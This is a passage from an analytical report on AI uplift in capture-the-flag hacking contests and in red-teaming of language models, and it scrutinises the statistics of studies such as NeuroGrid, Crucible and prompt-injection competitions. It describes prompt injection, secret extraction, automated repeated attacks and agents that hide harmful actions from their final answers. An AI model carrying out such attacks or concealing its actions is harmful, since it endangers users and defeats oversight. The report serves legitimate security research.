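Tang and colleagues conclude that players' poor prompts and missing context often limited results more than the model's reasoning did. Their strongest evidence is that agents writing their own prompts beat most human teams, even though the players had access to the same models. An agent with Sonnet 4.5 solved 12 of the 17 challenges, so the model was capable of more than most teams achieved with it. RAND's retest could not separate the effect of the model from the effect of how people used it, because Sperisen and colleagues changed both at the same time.

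Better prompts might not have closed the gap, because the tools differed as well. The best agent could run a command, read the result and try again without a human, while players had to copy each command out of a chat window and each result back into it. One attendee, in the blog post *William and Mary TribeCTF reflection*, described the contest's AI assistant as not "very helpful or interactive". The differences among the agents show how much tools can matter, since the Cybench agent also worked without a human but solved only three challenges with the best model.

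The agents also benefited from how the researchers ran and scored them. Each had up to three attempts at a challenge, with a larger budget each time. An agent with a 30 percent chance of solving a challenge on one attempt has a 66 percent chance of solving it in three independent attempts. Players could retry as often as they liked, but those who asked again in the same conversation did not get a fresh start. For Claude Code, the researchers wrote six versions of the instructions and reported the results of the best one.

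The coder also recorded 214 errors of logic and 182 fabrications in an estimated 1,150 replies from the model. The error rate was lower among experienced AI users, which suggests that better prompts might have prevented some of these mistakes. Still, errors this frequent put a heavy burden on whoever has to catch them, and beginners are the least able to do so.

The evidence on expertise is weaker than it looks. Participants rated themselves, and AI expertise was measured by how many security challenges they had already solved with AI. Someone who had solved more than ten could be good at solving them without being good at prompting. The paper also reports that 64 percent of those with little CTF knowledge but strong AI skills reached intermediate or high scores, and presents this as a sign that AI skill can make up for missing knowledge. But according to its other participant counts, that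 group should contain only three people, which makes 64 percent impossible.

The main limitation is that no group of players worked without AI, so the study cannot measure uplift. Some teams might have scored higher without the assistant. Xi and colleagues' contest also had no group without AI. There, 17 teams using chatbots solved an average of 2.7 of 16 challenges, two teams with agents solved 5.5, and three that combined the two approaches solved 7.7. This order is consistent with slow copying and weak prompts holding chatbot users back, but the teams chose their own methods, and those able to build an agent were probably stronger from the start.

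A direct test would give similar players the same agent and vary only who writes the instructions. If novices using an expert's prompts did as well as the expert, prompting would be the bottleneck. If they still did worse, the more likely cause would be that they missed something in the results.

Agents may be making the question less important for contests of this kind. At picoCTF in 2025, the teams ranked sixth to fiftieth solved 81 percent of the hard challenges. In 2026 they solved all of them. Nearly half of active first-time participants solved at least one hard challenge in 2026, more than double the share in 2025. Kearns and colleagues consider AI the most plausible explanation, although they could not see which tools people used.

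## Large competitions between AI-assisted and human-only teams

The university contest that Tang and colleagues studied had no players without AI. Hack The Box, a cybersecurity training company, included human-only teams in its much larger NeuroGrid contest. Teams had 72 hours in November 2025 to solve 36 challenges across nine fields and four difficulty levels. According to Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report*, 120 AI-assisted teams and 958 human-only teams attempted at least one challenge. The assisted teams connected AI agents to the contest platform and oversaw them, so the contest compares people directing agents with people working without AI.

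### How NeuroGrid measured the advantage

For each challenge, Hack The Box divided the share of assisted teams that solved it by the share of human-only teams that did. It then averaged these ratios so that challenges that many teams attempted would not dominate the result.

This "mean of ratios" can be much larger than the ratio between the two groups' average solve rates. Suppose a contest has two challenges. On the easy one, 60 percent of assisted teams and 40 percent of human-only teams succeed, a ratio of 1.5. On the hard one, 5 percent and 1 percent succeed, a ratio of 5. The mean of the ratios is 3.25, but assisted teams solve 32.5 percent of the challenges on average and human-only teams 20.5 percent, a ratio of about 1.6. The mean is also sensitive to rare successes. If five of 1,000 human-only teams solved the hard challenge instead of ten, its ratio would double to 10 and the mean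 would rise to 5.75.

| Teams compared | Solve rate, assisted ÷ human-only | Speed, assisted ÷ human-only |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Top 25% | 2.84 | – |
| Top 10% | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Top 5% | 1.69 | 4.1 |

Part of the 3.2 ratio arises because a larger share of human-only teams solved nothing. At least one challenge was solved by 87 of 120 assisted teams and 441 of 958 human-only teams. (Hack The Box gives the first figure as 73.3 percent, but 87 out of 120 is 72.5 percent.) Among teams that solved something, the average solve rate was 27 percent for assisted teams and 16 percent for human-only teams. Counting the teams that solved nothing as zeros lowers these rates to about 19.6 and 7.4 percent, a ratio of 2.7. The rest of the 3.2 probably comes from averaging ratios.

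Assisted teams were 1.6 times as likely to solve at least one challenge. Among teams that solved at least one, assisted teams solved 1.7 times as many. The higher chance of solving any could come from help with onboarding, as in RAND's trial. Assisted teams may also have been more committed, since a team that has set up an agent for a contest is less likely to look at one challenge and leave.

The advantage would shrink toward the top of the rankings even if AI helped everyone, because strong teams have less room to improve. If 60 percent of the best human-only teams solve a challenge, the solve rate of AI-assisted teams can be at most 1.67 times as high. Hack The Box also defined the top teams by their rank in the same contest rather than by earlier results. If it took the top 5 percent of each group, it compared about 6 assisted teams with 48 human-only ones.

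The speed figures use the median time among teams that solved each challenge. If times are counted from the start of the contest, a team can look faster by working on several challenges at once, even if each one takes just as long. For example, if each of four challenges takes three hours, a team that solves them one after another records times of 3, 6, 9 and 12 hours, an average of 7.5. A team running four agents at once could record 3 hours for all four and look 2.5 times faster. Hack The Box counts from the start in its 2026 benchmark. If it did so here too, part of the fourfold advantage may come from working in parallel.

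Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that assisted teams were marginally slower on average across all teams that solved anything, whereas Hack The Box reports that they were 43 percent faster. Averaging over all solves could explain the discrepancy, since assisted teams solved more of the difficult challenges, which take longer. A Hack The Box (2026) press release about the report describes the 4.1 figure as "up to 4.1x more output", but the best assisted teams' solve rate was only 1.69 times as high.

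### Difficulty and challenge type as stand-ins for stages

The assisted teams' advantage was 2.40 times on very easy challenges, 3.89 times on medium ones and 2.97 times on hard ones. These figures don't show which stages of the search the LLMs helped with, because challenges can be hard for different reasons. A challenge may have a well-hidden flaw, which tests ideation, or require many exact corrections to a known attack, which tests refinement. Others are hard only for people unfamiliar with the technology involved. The smaller advantage on hard challenges than on medium ones therefore doesn't establish that LLMs help with routine parts of a search but not with finding new ideas.

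Whether the advantage of AI-assisted teams grows or shrinks with difficulty also depends on the measure. AI-assisted teams solved 42.6 percent of very easy challenges and human-only teams solved 19.1 percent, a gap of 23.5 percentage points. On easy challenges the rates were 20.1 and 5.9 percent, so the gap fell to 14.2 points while the ratio rose from about 2.2 to 3.4.

The drop from medium to hard may come from three of the 36 challenges, which no assisted team solved and which therefore have a ratio of zero. If each of the four levels had nine challenges and all three of these were hard, the other six hard challenges would have an average ratio of about 4.5, higher than the medium level's 3.89. The advantage would then have kept growing with difficulty, except on those three challenges.

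Challenge type is a slightly better but still rough guide to which stages LLMs help with. The advantage was smallest in forensics (1.68) and largest in secure coding (5.15), which normally means repairing flawed code rather than attacking it. Most attack challenges, whatever their label, require an idea, several versions of it and some correction.

Tasks that start at different points in a search separate the stages better. *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers* (Shapira, 2026) lists results from BountyBench, which tests agents on real software. Agents scored 12.5 percent at detecting flaws, 67.5 percent at exploiting them and 90 percent at repairing them. An agent asked to exploit a known flaw doesn't have to think of it first, so the gap between the detection and exploitation scores suggests that ideation was the harder part. These scores are for older agents working alone, but a contest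 could give AI-assisted and human-only teams the same separate detection, exploitation and repair tasks.

### Whether creativity remains human

The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI-assisted team solved 32. Hack The Box concludes, mainly from this result, that creativity "remains a human stronghold". But there were eight times as many human-only teams, so even if AI made no difference at the top, the best of the 1,078 teams would be human-only 89 percent of the time. The result is evidence against a large advantage for AI among the very best teams, but only weak evidence about creativity.

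The same doubt applies to the three challenges that no assisted team solved. If only 5 of the 958 human-only teams solved a challenge, there is about a 53 percent chance that 120 equally good teams would all fail it. The assisted teams also included people, who could have supplied any human creativity those challenges needed, unless they were too busy supervising the agents or less skilled than the best human-only players.

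Hack The Box also says the best teams were nearly equal in coding and reverse engineering, which it calls creative fields, but the ratios it gives for them, 2.09 and 2.17, don't support this. If those ratios describe the top 5 percent, assisted teams solved about twice as many challenges, a larger advantage than the 1.69 average for that group. If they describe all teams, they are not evidence about the best ones. Assisted teams had their smallest advantage in forensics, which few people would call the most creative field.

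*The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues, 2026) argues more narrowly that AI struggles with flaws nobody has yet written about, and that this difficulty fades once someone does. At the 2026 Insomni'hack contest, the top team used AI to solve 27 of 30 challenges. Of the remaining three, one was so large that the organisers had to hand it out physically, one required playing a video game on a console, and one required tricking the organisers in person. People had an advantage on these because they could handle physical objects and talk to the organisers, whether or not they were more creative.

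### Who chose to use AI

The most serious weakness of NeuroGrid is that teams chose whether to use AI. Someone who can connect an agent to a contest platform probably programs well and may have prepared for weeks. Hack The Box did not match the groups on skill or earlier results, so the 3.2 figure combines the effect of AI with existing differences between the teams. Self-selection could also hide some of AI's benefit, if the strongest traditional players preferred to compete without it.

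Human-only teams may also have used chatbots, as control groups in trials sometimes do. The organiser sylvie, writing about the 2026 RITSEC contest, describes an earlier event with a separate "humans only" scoreboard that carried no prizes, so players had little reason to lie about using AI. LakeCTF banned AI from its finals, and its organisers told EPFL, the Swiss university that hosts it, that the ban revealed differences between teams in skill and preparation. Finals like these could provide a cleaner human baseline if organisers later gave the same challenges to AI-assisted teams.

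Hack The Box also has a commercial interest in the answer, because it sells training for people and for AI agents, and the report recommends that companies invest in both. That doesn't make the counts wrong, but the claims most useful for selling training, such as the importance of human judgement, have the weakest support.

### The 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark

In Hack The Box's 2026 contest for corporate security teams, teams could register accounts specifically for agents. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* counts 93 of these accounts across 54 teams. Of the top 25 teams, 17 had agent accounts, compared with only 16 of the next 75. Agent accounts made up 2.7 percent of all accounts and earned 4.6 percent of the points.

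This association would appear even if agents were useless, as long as strong teams were more likely to try them. Strong teams have more programmers who can set up an agent and more employers willing to pay for one. The counts also leave out anyone who ran an agent and submitted its answers from a personal account, so some teams listed without agents may have used them heavily. Hack The Box itself says that the association does not prove cause. A better test would give agents to a random half of the teams that asked for them, or at least compare each team's results before and after it adopted one.

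Results over time are also hard to interpret. Fifteen teams solved every challenge in 2026, up from two in 2024 and three in 2025. The median solve came 1,564 minutes into the contest in 2024, 978 minutes in 2025 and 827 in 2026. About 80 percent of the gain in speed came in the first year, while nearly all the growth in complete solutions came in the second. A single cause should have improved both at once, unless faster tools first sped up work on challenges teams could already solve and only later helped them solve the hardest ones. The challenges and the participants also changed from year to year.

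### What changes as people do less

In Xi and colleagues' student contest, described earlier, teams could use chatbots, agents or both on the same 16 challenges. The shares below come from the paper's counts for each challenge.

| Type of challenge | Chatbots (17 teams) | Agents (2 teams) | Both (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography (4) | 38% | 63% | 75% |
| Web (3) | 29% | 50% | 33% |
| Reverse engineering (3) | 12% | 0% | 44% |
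| Exploiting memory flaws (5) | 5% | 20% | 27% |
| Other (1) | 18% | 50% | 100% |

The paper's summary differs in places. It lists 60 percent on cryptography challenges for teams using both, and an average of 2.7 solved challenges for chatbot teams, although the counts imply 3.2.

Xi and colleagues conclude that agents help most with challenges that need repeated testing and tool use, such as exploiting memory flaws. That would make refinement the stage where autonomy matters. The ratios support this conclusion, since teams using both approaches did almost six times as well as chatbot teams on memory flaws and twice as well on cryptography. But the gap in percentage points is larger for cryptography, at 37 points against 22 for memory flaws. With two or three teams in a group, one team can also reverse a result. The reverse engineering results might mean that agents needed a person to interpret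 unfamiliar programs, or only that two particular agents were bad at it.

A run labelled autonomous can still rely on a person for the idea. The organisers rejected some supposedly autonomous runs in which someone had told the agent what kind of flaw to look for. Such a hint takes seconds to write, so a record of time spent would show almost no human involvement, even though the person did the ideation.

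Beginners can build agents with some teaching. In a separate part of the contest, 29 beginners in 18 teams had five weeks, video tutorials and an instructor, and every team submitted an agent. Nearly all the agents used the same simple design, in which one model plans, runs a tool and reads the result. The organisers had chosen challenges that ChatGPT could already solve, so this is better evidence that beginners can learn to build agents than that they can use them to attack difficult targets.

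Schachner and Wachter followed one beginner for almost a year. The student had worked with computer systems for about six years but had never entered a hacking contest. The student used CAI, a framework for running hacking agents, to attempt five challenges from an Austrian national contest. The researchers compared the results with those of 29 people who had tried the same challenges. The student explored many strategies and spent little time on each. The agent gave the student an overview of unfamiliar work and some structure for starting it.

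Trying many strategies with little effort is an advantage if the attempts are informative, but the study counted only failed strategies as attempts, so a high count may also mean poor guesses. The student was one of the study's two authors, and more than two-thirds of the comparison group had some experience using AI. The study can therefore suggest how an agent helps a beginner, but it cannot measure uplift.

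Macaulay and colleagues describe a beginner who had difficulty verifying an AI assistant's answer. Asked to reconstruct a ship's route from several records, the assistant confidently gave a wrong answer. The player noticed only after going back to the coordinates and calculating the distances by hand. In another event, the organisers supplied a model that could explain concepts but not solve challenges. One player the researchers interviewed said many teams tried to make it solve the challenges, failed, and lost interest instead of working on them. Access to AI can therefore weaken a beginner's persistence as well as strengthen it, at least when the AI is less capable than expected.

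People who do little during a contest may have done a lot of work beforehand. In a 2025 contest between agents and human teams, CAI came 20th out of 403 registered teams and an agent called Imperturbable came 33rd, according to Shapira. The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions* reports that CAI's team had spent about 500 hours building its system, while Imperturbable's developer had spent 17 hours, mostly on prompts. CAI finished only 13 places higher despite the much longer preparation, which suggests that an attacker could get most of the benefit of an agent without much engineering.

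### Elite contests in 2026

NeuroGrid's upper limit of 32 challenges dates from November 2025, and results from harder contests have changed quickly. In April 2025, Anthropic entered Claude in the difficult PlaidCTF contest, where it solved no challenges. A year later, at BSidesSF, a team called Veria Labs solved all 52 challenges with a system that ran several models on each challenge at once and shared useful findings between them. Shapira reports that 16 of the 688 teams reached the same maximum score. When so many teams finish, their ranking depends on speed, and Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) argues that speed depends on how much a team can spend on agents and computers. Macaulay and colleagues mention a team that reportedly spent about $8,000 on AI at one event in October 2025.

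Running different models side by side also partly addresses the problem that Yu and colleagues' testers converged on one entry point. Models with different weaknesses are less likely to miss the same flaw, and one model's discovery can help another that is stuck make progress.

Macaulay and colleagues report that LLMs solved all but one of the challenges in exploiting compiled programs in the 2026 qualifying round for DiceCTF. DiceCTF's challenges of this kind are among the hardest anywhere, and players had long thought AI would struggle with such work because it requires patience and specialised tools. In April 2026, however, Include Security still judged that agents alone could not solve most challenges at the hardest contests, such as DEF CON.

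Codegate, a contest held in Seoul in July 2026, gave the clearest comparison between an agent alone and teams with people. It admitted an autonomous "AI hacker" to its finals. The agent was in seventh place on the first day (김, 2026, *KAIST AI해커 7위...수시로 순위 변경*) but finished 18th (유, 2026, *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*) in a division with 20 finalist teams (박, 2026, *88개국 3333명 참가 '코드게이트 2026' 성료…韓 2·3위 차지*). 유 also reports that the way teams combined several AI models helped decide the winner, so the agent was competing against people with agents of their own. Its low rank suggests that skilled people still added a lot to AI at that time, at least compared with this one system.

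The DEF CON finals in August are less conclusive. 김 (2026), in *세계 해킹 올림픽서 순수 한국팀 첫 세계 2위...'데프콘 34'서 시선*, reports that an all-Korean team came second, but a team's ranking doesn't show how much of the work its agents did. Organisers of an April contest at DEF CON Singapore had worked hard to make challenges that LLMs could not easily solve, according to uzyn (2026), in *TISC @ DEF CON Singapore 2026 finals*. When organisers choose challenges partly because AI fails at them, those failures make the AI look less capable than it could be against ordinary targets.

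Even the July result may already be out of date, given the December results Kovacs reported for OpenAI's newest models. A contest between those models working alone and skilled people directing them would show whether the people still make a difference.

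## Manual and automated attacks on language models

The contests described so far targeted networks, programs and files. An attempt to attack a language model is usually just a message, which takes seconds to send and gets an immediate reply, and a simple program can send thousands. Attacks on LLMs are therefore useful for studying how much a search depends on good ideas and how much on the number of attempts.

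*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analyses 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges. The data come from Crucible, a free platform run by the security company Dreadnode, and cover 400 days from February 2024 to March 2025. In many challenges, the user has to get a model to reveal a secret it is meant to protect. In others, the user has to make the model produce a particular text or misuse a connected tool, such as a database. Users could type messages into a chat window or send them from code, and Crucible supplied code templates.

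The number of attempts varied widely among users. The median was 18 and the mean was 128, while one user made 37,698, more than a sixth of the total. About a quarter of all attempts were on a single challenge. About 41 percent of users solved no challenges.

### How the researchers identified automation

Mulla and colleagues had to infer from the logs which users were running a program. They divided the attempts into sessions, in which one user worked on one challenge without pausing for more than five minutes. They classified the clearest cases with simple rules. A session with more than 1,000 attempts, or more than 40 within a minute, counted as automated, and one with ten or fewer counted as manual. For the rest, they trained a classifier on features such as the number of attempts and the regularity of their timing. Two LLMs then read the sessions that looked automated and gave their own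 judgements.

The final count was 868 automated sessions out of 19,823, or 4.4 percent. The two LLMs disagreed considerably, labelling 580 and 881 sessions as automated. According to the paper, one vote was enough to label a session automated, but that rule should have produced a count of at least 881. The researchers expect that they mislabelled some manual sessions as automated.

The success rates are per effort, where an effort is everything one user did on one challenge. An effort counted as automated if any of its sessions was automated. Efforts that also included manual sessions were hybrids, but still counted towards the automated total.

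### Success with and without automation

| Type of effort | Number | Share that solved the challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Manual only | about 6,280 | 47.6% |
| Any automation | 347 | 69.5% |
| Automation only | 160 | 76.9% |
| Hybrid | 187 | 63.1% |

Efforts with any automation were about 1.5 times as likely to succeed. They made up only 5.2 percent of all efforts, though the paper sometimes calls this figure the share of users or of attacks.

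Differences between the challenges do not explain the gap. Automated efforts did better on 25 of the 30 challenges. Based on the paper's success rates for each challenge, manual users would have solved about 48 percent if they had faced the same mix of challenges as users with automation, which is almost exactly the share they did solve.

Differences between users might explain the gap in success rates, because users chose their own method. Someone who sends three messages and leaves counts as a manual failure, while someone who writes a script has already decided to keep trying. If a third of the manual efforts came from casual visitors who succeeded 10 percent of the time, the other two-thirds must have succeeded 66 percent of the time, nearly as often as the efforts with automation. Persistent users may also be more skilled. But some users probably turned to automation only after failing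 by hand, which would make automation look less useful than it was.

Automated sessions also involved many more attempts. Mulla and colleagues report an average of 472.5 per automated session and 8.0 per manual one. The 472.5 figure can't be right for all 868 automated sessions, because they would then contain 410,000 attempts, nearly twice as many as the whole dataset. Subtracting the attempts in manual sessions from the total leaves at most about 72 per automated session. That is still nine times the manual average, so the success rates compare groups that made very different numbers of attempts.

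### Where manual work was faster

Among users who solved a challenge, the median time was 1.5 minutes for manual efforts and 11.6 minutes for automated ones. Manual efforts were 5.2 times faster according to the paper, though the ratio of the two medians is 7.7.

Its table of average times covers 27 challenges that users solved both manually and with automation, and manual efforts were faster on 18 of them. The caption gives the times in hours, but they must be minutes, because one average would otherwise be 313 days, for a challenge whose first listed model went into service only 178 days before the end of the data.

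| Type of challenge | Manual efforts faster | Automated efforts more successful |
|---|---|---|
| Making the model produce a set text | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Attacking through a connected tool or database | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| A series on extracting a secret | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Getting around a limit on output length | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Other | 8 of 11 | 10 of 11 |

The way Mulla and colleagues measured time favours manual work. They counted all the time from a user's first attempt to the solution, including breaks. If someone tried by hand in the evening, slept, and finished with a script the next morning, the whole night counts as automated solving time. About half of the automated solutions came from hybrid efforts, so this could have happened often. Sessions of ten or fewer attempts were classified as manual, so a script that succeeded on its fifth message would count as a fast manual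 solution. Mulla and colleagues also point out that people don't automate a challenge they can solve by hand in a few minutes.

The times for some challenges are unreliable. For one secret-extraction challenge, manual users are 6.7 times faster than automated ones in the text, but the table lists 0.6 minutes for automated users and 321 for manual users. Using medians in one and averages in the other could not explain this contradiction. The text also gives a manual solving time for a database challenge that, according to the table, nobody solved by hand.

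### Do people supply the strategy and programs the coverage?

Mulla and colleagues conclude that people are better at finding a promising approach and programs are better at testing its many variations. They recommend combining the two, which in this report's terms means that people would do the ideation and programs would do the variant generation. They illustrate the contrast with an automated session that succeeded on its 614th attempt and a manual one that succeeded on its 12th, but two chosen examples can't show which pattern is typical.

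Hybrid efforts did worse than automation alone by nearly 14 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 10 points if the efforts were independent of each other. This gap could arise even if switching methods did no harm, although it looks like evidence against the recommendation, since one might expect hybrid efforts to do at least as well as automation alone if the combination were best.

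Suppose 100 people each start with a script that has a 60 percent chance of solving a challenge in one session. Sixty succeed and stop. Of the other 40, 20 give up and 20 continue by hand, again with a 60 percent chance, so 12 of those 20 succeed. The success rate is then 75 percent (60 of 80) for people who used only automation and 60 percent (12 of 20) for people who used both methods, even though the two methods were equally good. The rates differ because people who fail with the script and continue by hand leave the automation-only group, while those who then fail by hand have no third session and stay in the group that used both.

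The label also doesn't reliably show who had the ideas. A person wrote or set up every script, and may have worked out the approach on paper or on an earlier challenge, in which case the effort would look purely automated. In a hybrid effort, a person may have tried one idea by hand and then run a script based on a different one. So the hybrid results neither support nor refute the recommendation. The recommendation also rests on the difference between creative and systematic challenges, which is just as unclear. The paper uses one challenge in the secret-extraction series as its example of human creativity and describes another in the same series as a case of systematic exploration.

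### What repeated attempts do by themselves

Making more attempts can raise the chance of success even if the attempts don't improve, so a person using a script could seem far more capable than someone with equally little insight who spends ten minutes working by hand. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. On Crucible, 1.97 percent of all attempts succeeded. At that rate, a user making 18 attempts, the median number, would succeed at least once about 30 percent of the time, and a user making 128, the average, would do so about 92 percent of the time.

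The chance that an attempt succeeds varies by target, however. On Crucible, it ranged from 28 percent on the easiest challenge to 0.03 percent on the hardest. Suppose that half of all targets are impossible to break and attempts on the other half succeed 3.94 percent of the time, which gives the same 1.97 percent overall. After 128 attempts on each target, an attacker would have broken nearly all of the breakable half and none of the rest. That is about 50 percent of targets, compared with 92 percent if every attempt had a 1.97 percent chance of success.

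Attempts are also not independent. Rewordings of one bad idea tend to fail together, as they did for the players in Tang and colleagues' contest who kept rephrasing the same request. But when an attacker learns something from a failed attempt, the next one is more likely to succeed.

Tests that report results at several numbers of attempts show how much repeated attempts matter. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from a prompt injection benchmark by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model will process. VentureBeat, a technology news outlet, reports similar figures from Anthropic's documentation for a model released in February 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) repeated five attacks on a 2024 model 25 times each for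 its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*.

| Test | Success with one attempt | Number of attempts | Actual success | Success if attempts were independent and equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Decoder | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| The Decoder | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| VentureBeat, without safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | nearly 100% |
| CAISI | 57% | 25 | 80% | nearly 100% |

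In the Gray Swan benchmark, the first ten attempts did almost as well as the formula predicts, but the next ninety added less than 30 points because the first ten had already broken the easy cases. The model in VentureBeat's report also resisted all 200 attempts in a more restricted setting. An attacker who has already tried a hard target many times probably needs a different idea more than another hundred attempts.

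### The value of a new idea

CAISI's test also gives a rough measure of how much new ideas help. The strongest attack already in a public test suite succeeded 11 percent of the time against the 2024 model. CAISI and AISI staff then developed attacks specifically for this model, and the best one succeeded 81 percent of the time on tasks they had not used during development. The new attacks raised the success rate by 70 percentage points, compared with 23 points from 25 repetitions.

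These gains are not directly comparable, because they come from different sets of tasks and start from different levels. A success rate that starts at 57 percent can rise by at most 43 points. To separate the effect of new attacks from the effect of repeated attempts, CAISI would have to run the old and new attacks on the same tasks, both once and 25 times. Developing the new attacks also took an unreported number of attempts, so the 70-point gain reflects refining the attacks as well as thinking of them.

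A public competition on attacking AI agents, held in late 2025, gives some indirect evidence. In it, 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). An attempt succeeded only if the agent did something harmful without revealing it in its final answer. For every model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the contest, which at first sight suggests that the number of attempts matters most.

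But for several models the growth also sped up at certain points, which the researchers link to participants discovering effective strategies and then reusing them. One person adapted a single good idea into 63 nearly identical attacks, which worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The overall rate can still look steady if each new idea replaces an older one that has stopped producing successes, or if many people are at different stages of their own searches.

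Attack ideas also differ in how well they transfer between models. Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. Attacks that had beaten the most resistant model succeeded against each of the others 44 to 81 percent of the time, while none of those that had beaten one of the weakest models worked on the most resistant one. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, written by staff who helped analyse the data, highlights the same pattern. A count of successes doesn't distinguish attacks that transfer widely from those that don't. Many attacks also failed when the researchers replayed them on the model they had originally beaten, so part of the count was luck. An attacker who needs an attack to work on demand would have to test it repeatedly.

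Automated attackers can inflate the count even more. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, describes an experiment from *PIPETTE* (2026) in which two programs attacked one small model. One found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers retrained a copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies with kinds of attack they had not seen. At worst, attackers hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks, and the other copy in 11. That gap could be chance, but the larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups. The researchers think this happened because both programs had mostly reworded a few ideas. *AutoPI* (2026) recommends that tests report how many distinct techniques succeeded at least once, alongside the success rate. This would make it much easier to tell which stage an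 LLM helps with, because the number of techniques is closer to a measure of ideation, and the number of successes is closer to a measure of variant generation.

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of refinement itself more directly. An LLM attacked another model, either making every attempt independently or seeing the result of each attempt before making the next. With the same number of queries, refinement gave the higher success rate, and its lead grew as that number increased. The attacker was the same model both times, so the difference can't be due to skill or the number of queries. However, the LLM worked alone, and people may gain more or less from feedback.

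### Problems in comparing people with programs

A success rate is hard to interpret unless we know what counts as one try. In the late-2025 competition, participants could test an attack several times before submitting it for judging. They succeeded on 3.2 percent of attempts but 12.8 percent of submissions. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that researchers often compare success on a single try with success on the best of many. They liken this to comparing one drug's survival rate after two years with another's after three. Crucible's rates of 47.6 and 69.5 percent are also hard to compare, because both count anyone who eventually succeeded and the automated efforts had far more tries.

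*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes an earlier public contest in which more than 60,000 of 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or about 3.3 percent. The late-2025 competition had almost the same success rate, but the models, tasks and definitions of success were different, so the similarity doesn't show that attackers or defences stayed the same.

For *Render Before Reading* (2026), seven experts spent 144 hours devising 2,894 attacks, of which 386 succeeded against at least one model. The attacks cost about $20,000, or roughly $7 each and $52 per success. Their 13 percent success rate is nearly seven times Crucible's rate per attempt, but the experts were paid specialists, and an attack counted if it worked on any one of several models. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues caution in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that human testing is expensive and people differ in skill, so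 a gap between human and automated results may come from the budget or the choice of people.

OpenAI's comparison has some of these problems. Wallace and colleagues took scenarios from the late-2025 competition's dataset, removed the human-written attacks, and had LLMs write new ones. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human attacks on average when it wrote a single attack without testing it, and considerably better when it could test its attacks first. GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI had trained specifically to attack other models, did best. The people had worked under contest conditions and the models with their own allowance of test queries, so the effort on each side was not equal. Wallace and colleagues also note that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would not consider. The test fixed the scenario, the goal and the place where the attack would go, which removed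 part of the ideation.

### Automation is not the same as help from an LLM

The Crucible study cannot show how much LLMs help attackers, because its automated sessions include ordinary scripts. A script that sends prepared messages and an LLM that reads each reply and writes the next message would both have the regular timing of a program. The script helps only with sending variants, while the LLM could also help with ideas and refinement. Mulla and colleagues say that many automated users adjusted their attempts in response to feedback, but do not report how many used an LLM to do it.

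The manual group could also include users who had help from an LLM, since someone who asked a chatbot for suggestions and typed them in by hand would have looked entirely manual. If many users did this, the gap between manual and automated efforts would understate the difference between working with and without that help.

The targets were also weak by current standards. Many challenges ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and most of the others ran on small or older open-weight models. If a few dozen careless attempts are enough to break a target, an attacker may not need good ideas. Newer models resist more of the easy attacks, so making many attempts is probably less useful without new ideas or refinement. GPT-5.5 showed this pattern as an attacker in another of OpenAI's tests, where it did about as well as GPT-Red on easy tasks but stopped making progress on harder ones, although it could keep trying.

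Getting started has become harder as well. In October 2026, Gray Swan opened its largest competition yet, with $300,000 in prizes for attacks on agents. Its chief executive said in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) that setting up such attacks takes much more technical knowledge than fooling a chatbot did in 2024, when the platform's best attacker was a lawyer. He said fewer people are now able and willing to do it, though he thought a student from a non-technical field could still become competent fairly quickly. An LLM that explained the set-up might therefore add more attackers than one that wrote better messages, but the competition has no comparison group working without AI. Experiments that gave only some participants a suggestion tool come closer to measuring the effect of such help.

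## Suggestion tools for people writing adversarial examples

Some researchers have gone further than the Crucible study. They gave people writing adversarial examples, which are texts meant to make a model err, a tool that suggests text, and measured how much faster or more often they succeeded. These experiments don't isolate a single stage of an attack perfectly, but they come closer than a trial that gives people a chatbot for the whole attack.

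### Questions that fool a question-answering model

In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) paid crowdworkers to write questions that a person could answer from a given passage but a model would get wrong. Some workers wrote every question themselves, while others saw suggestions from a second model, which they could use, change or ignore. The researchers also ran parallel conditions in which workers wrote questions without trying to fool a model.

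| Workers' aim | Help | Seconds per question | Questions that fooled the model | Minutes of work per fooling question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fool the model | None | 61.5 | 1.86% | 55 |
| Fool the model | Fastest version of the tool | 38.5 | 5.63% | 11 |
| Fool the model | Version with the highest fooling rate | 56.3 | 9.53% | 10 |
| Ordinary questions | None | 57.2 | 0.6% | about 160 |
| Ordinary questions | More candidates | 37.5 | 0.6% | about 105 |
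| Ordinary questions | Candidates likely to fool a model | 55.6 | 4.02% | 23 |

The last column divides the time per question by the fooling rate, so it is only a rough estimate.

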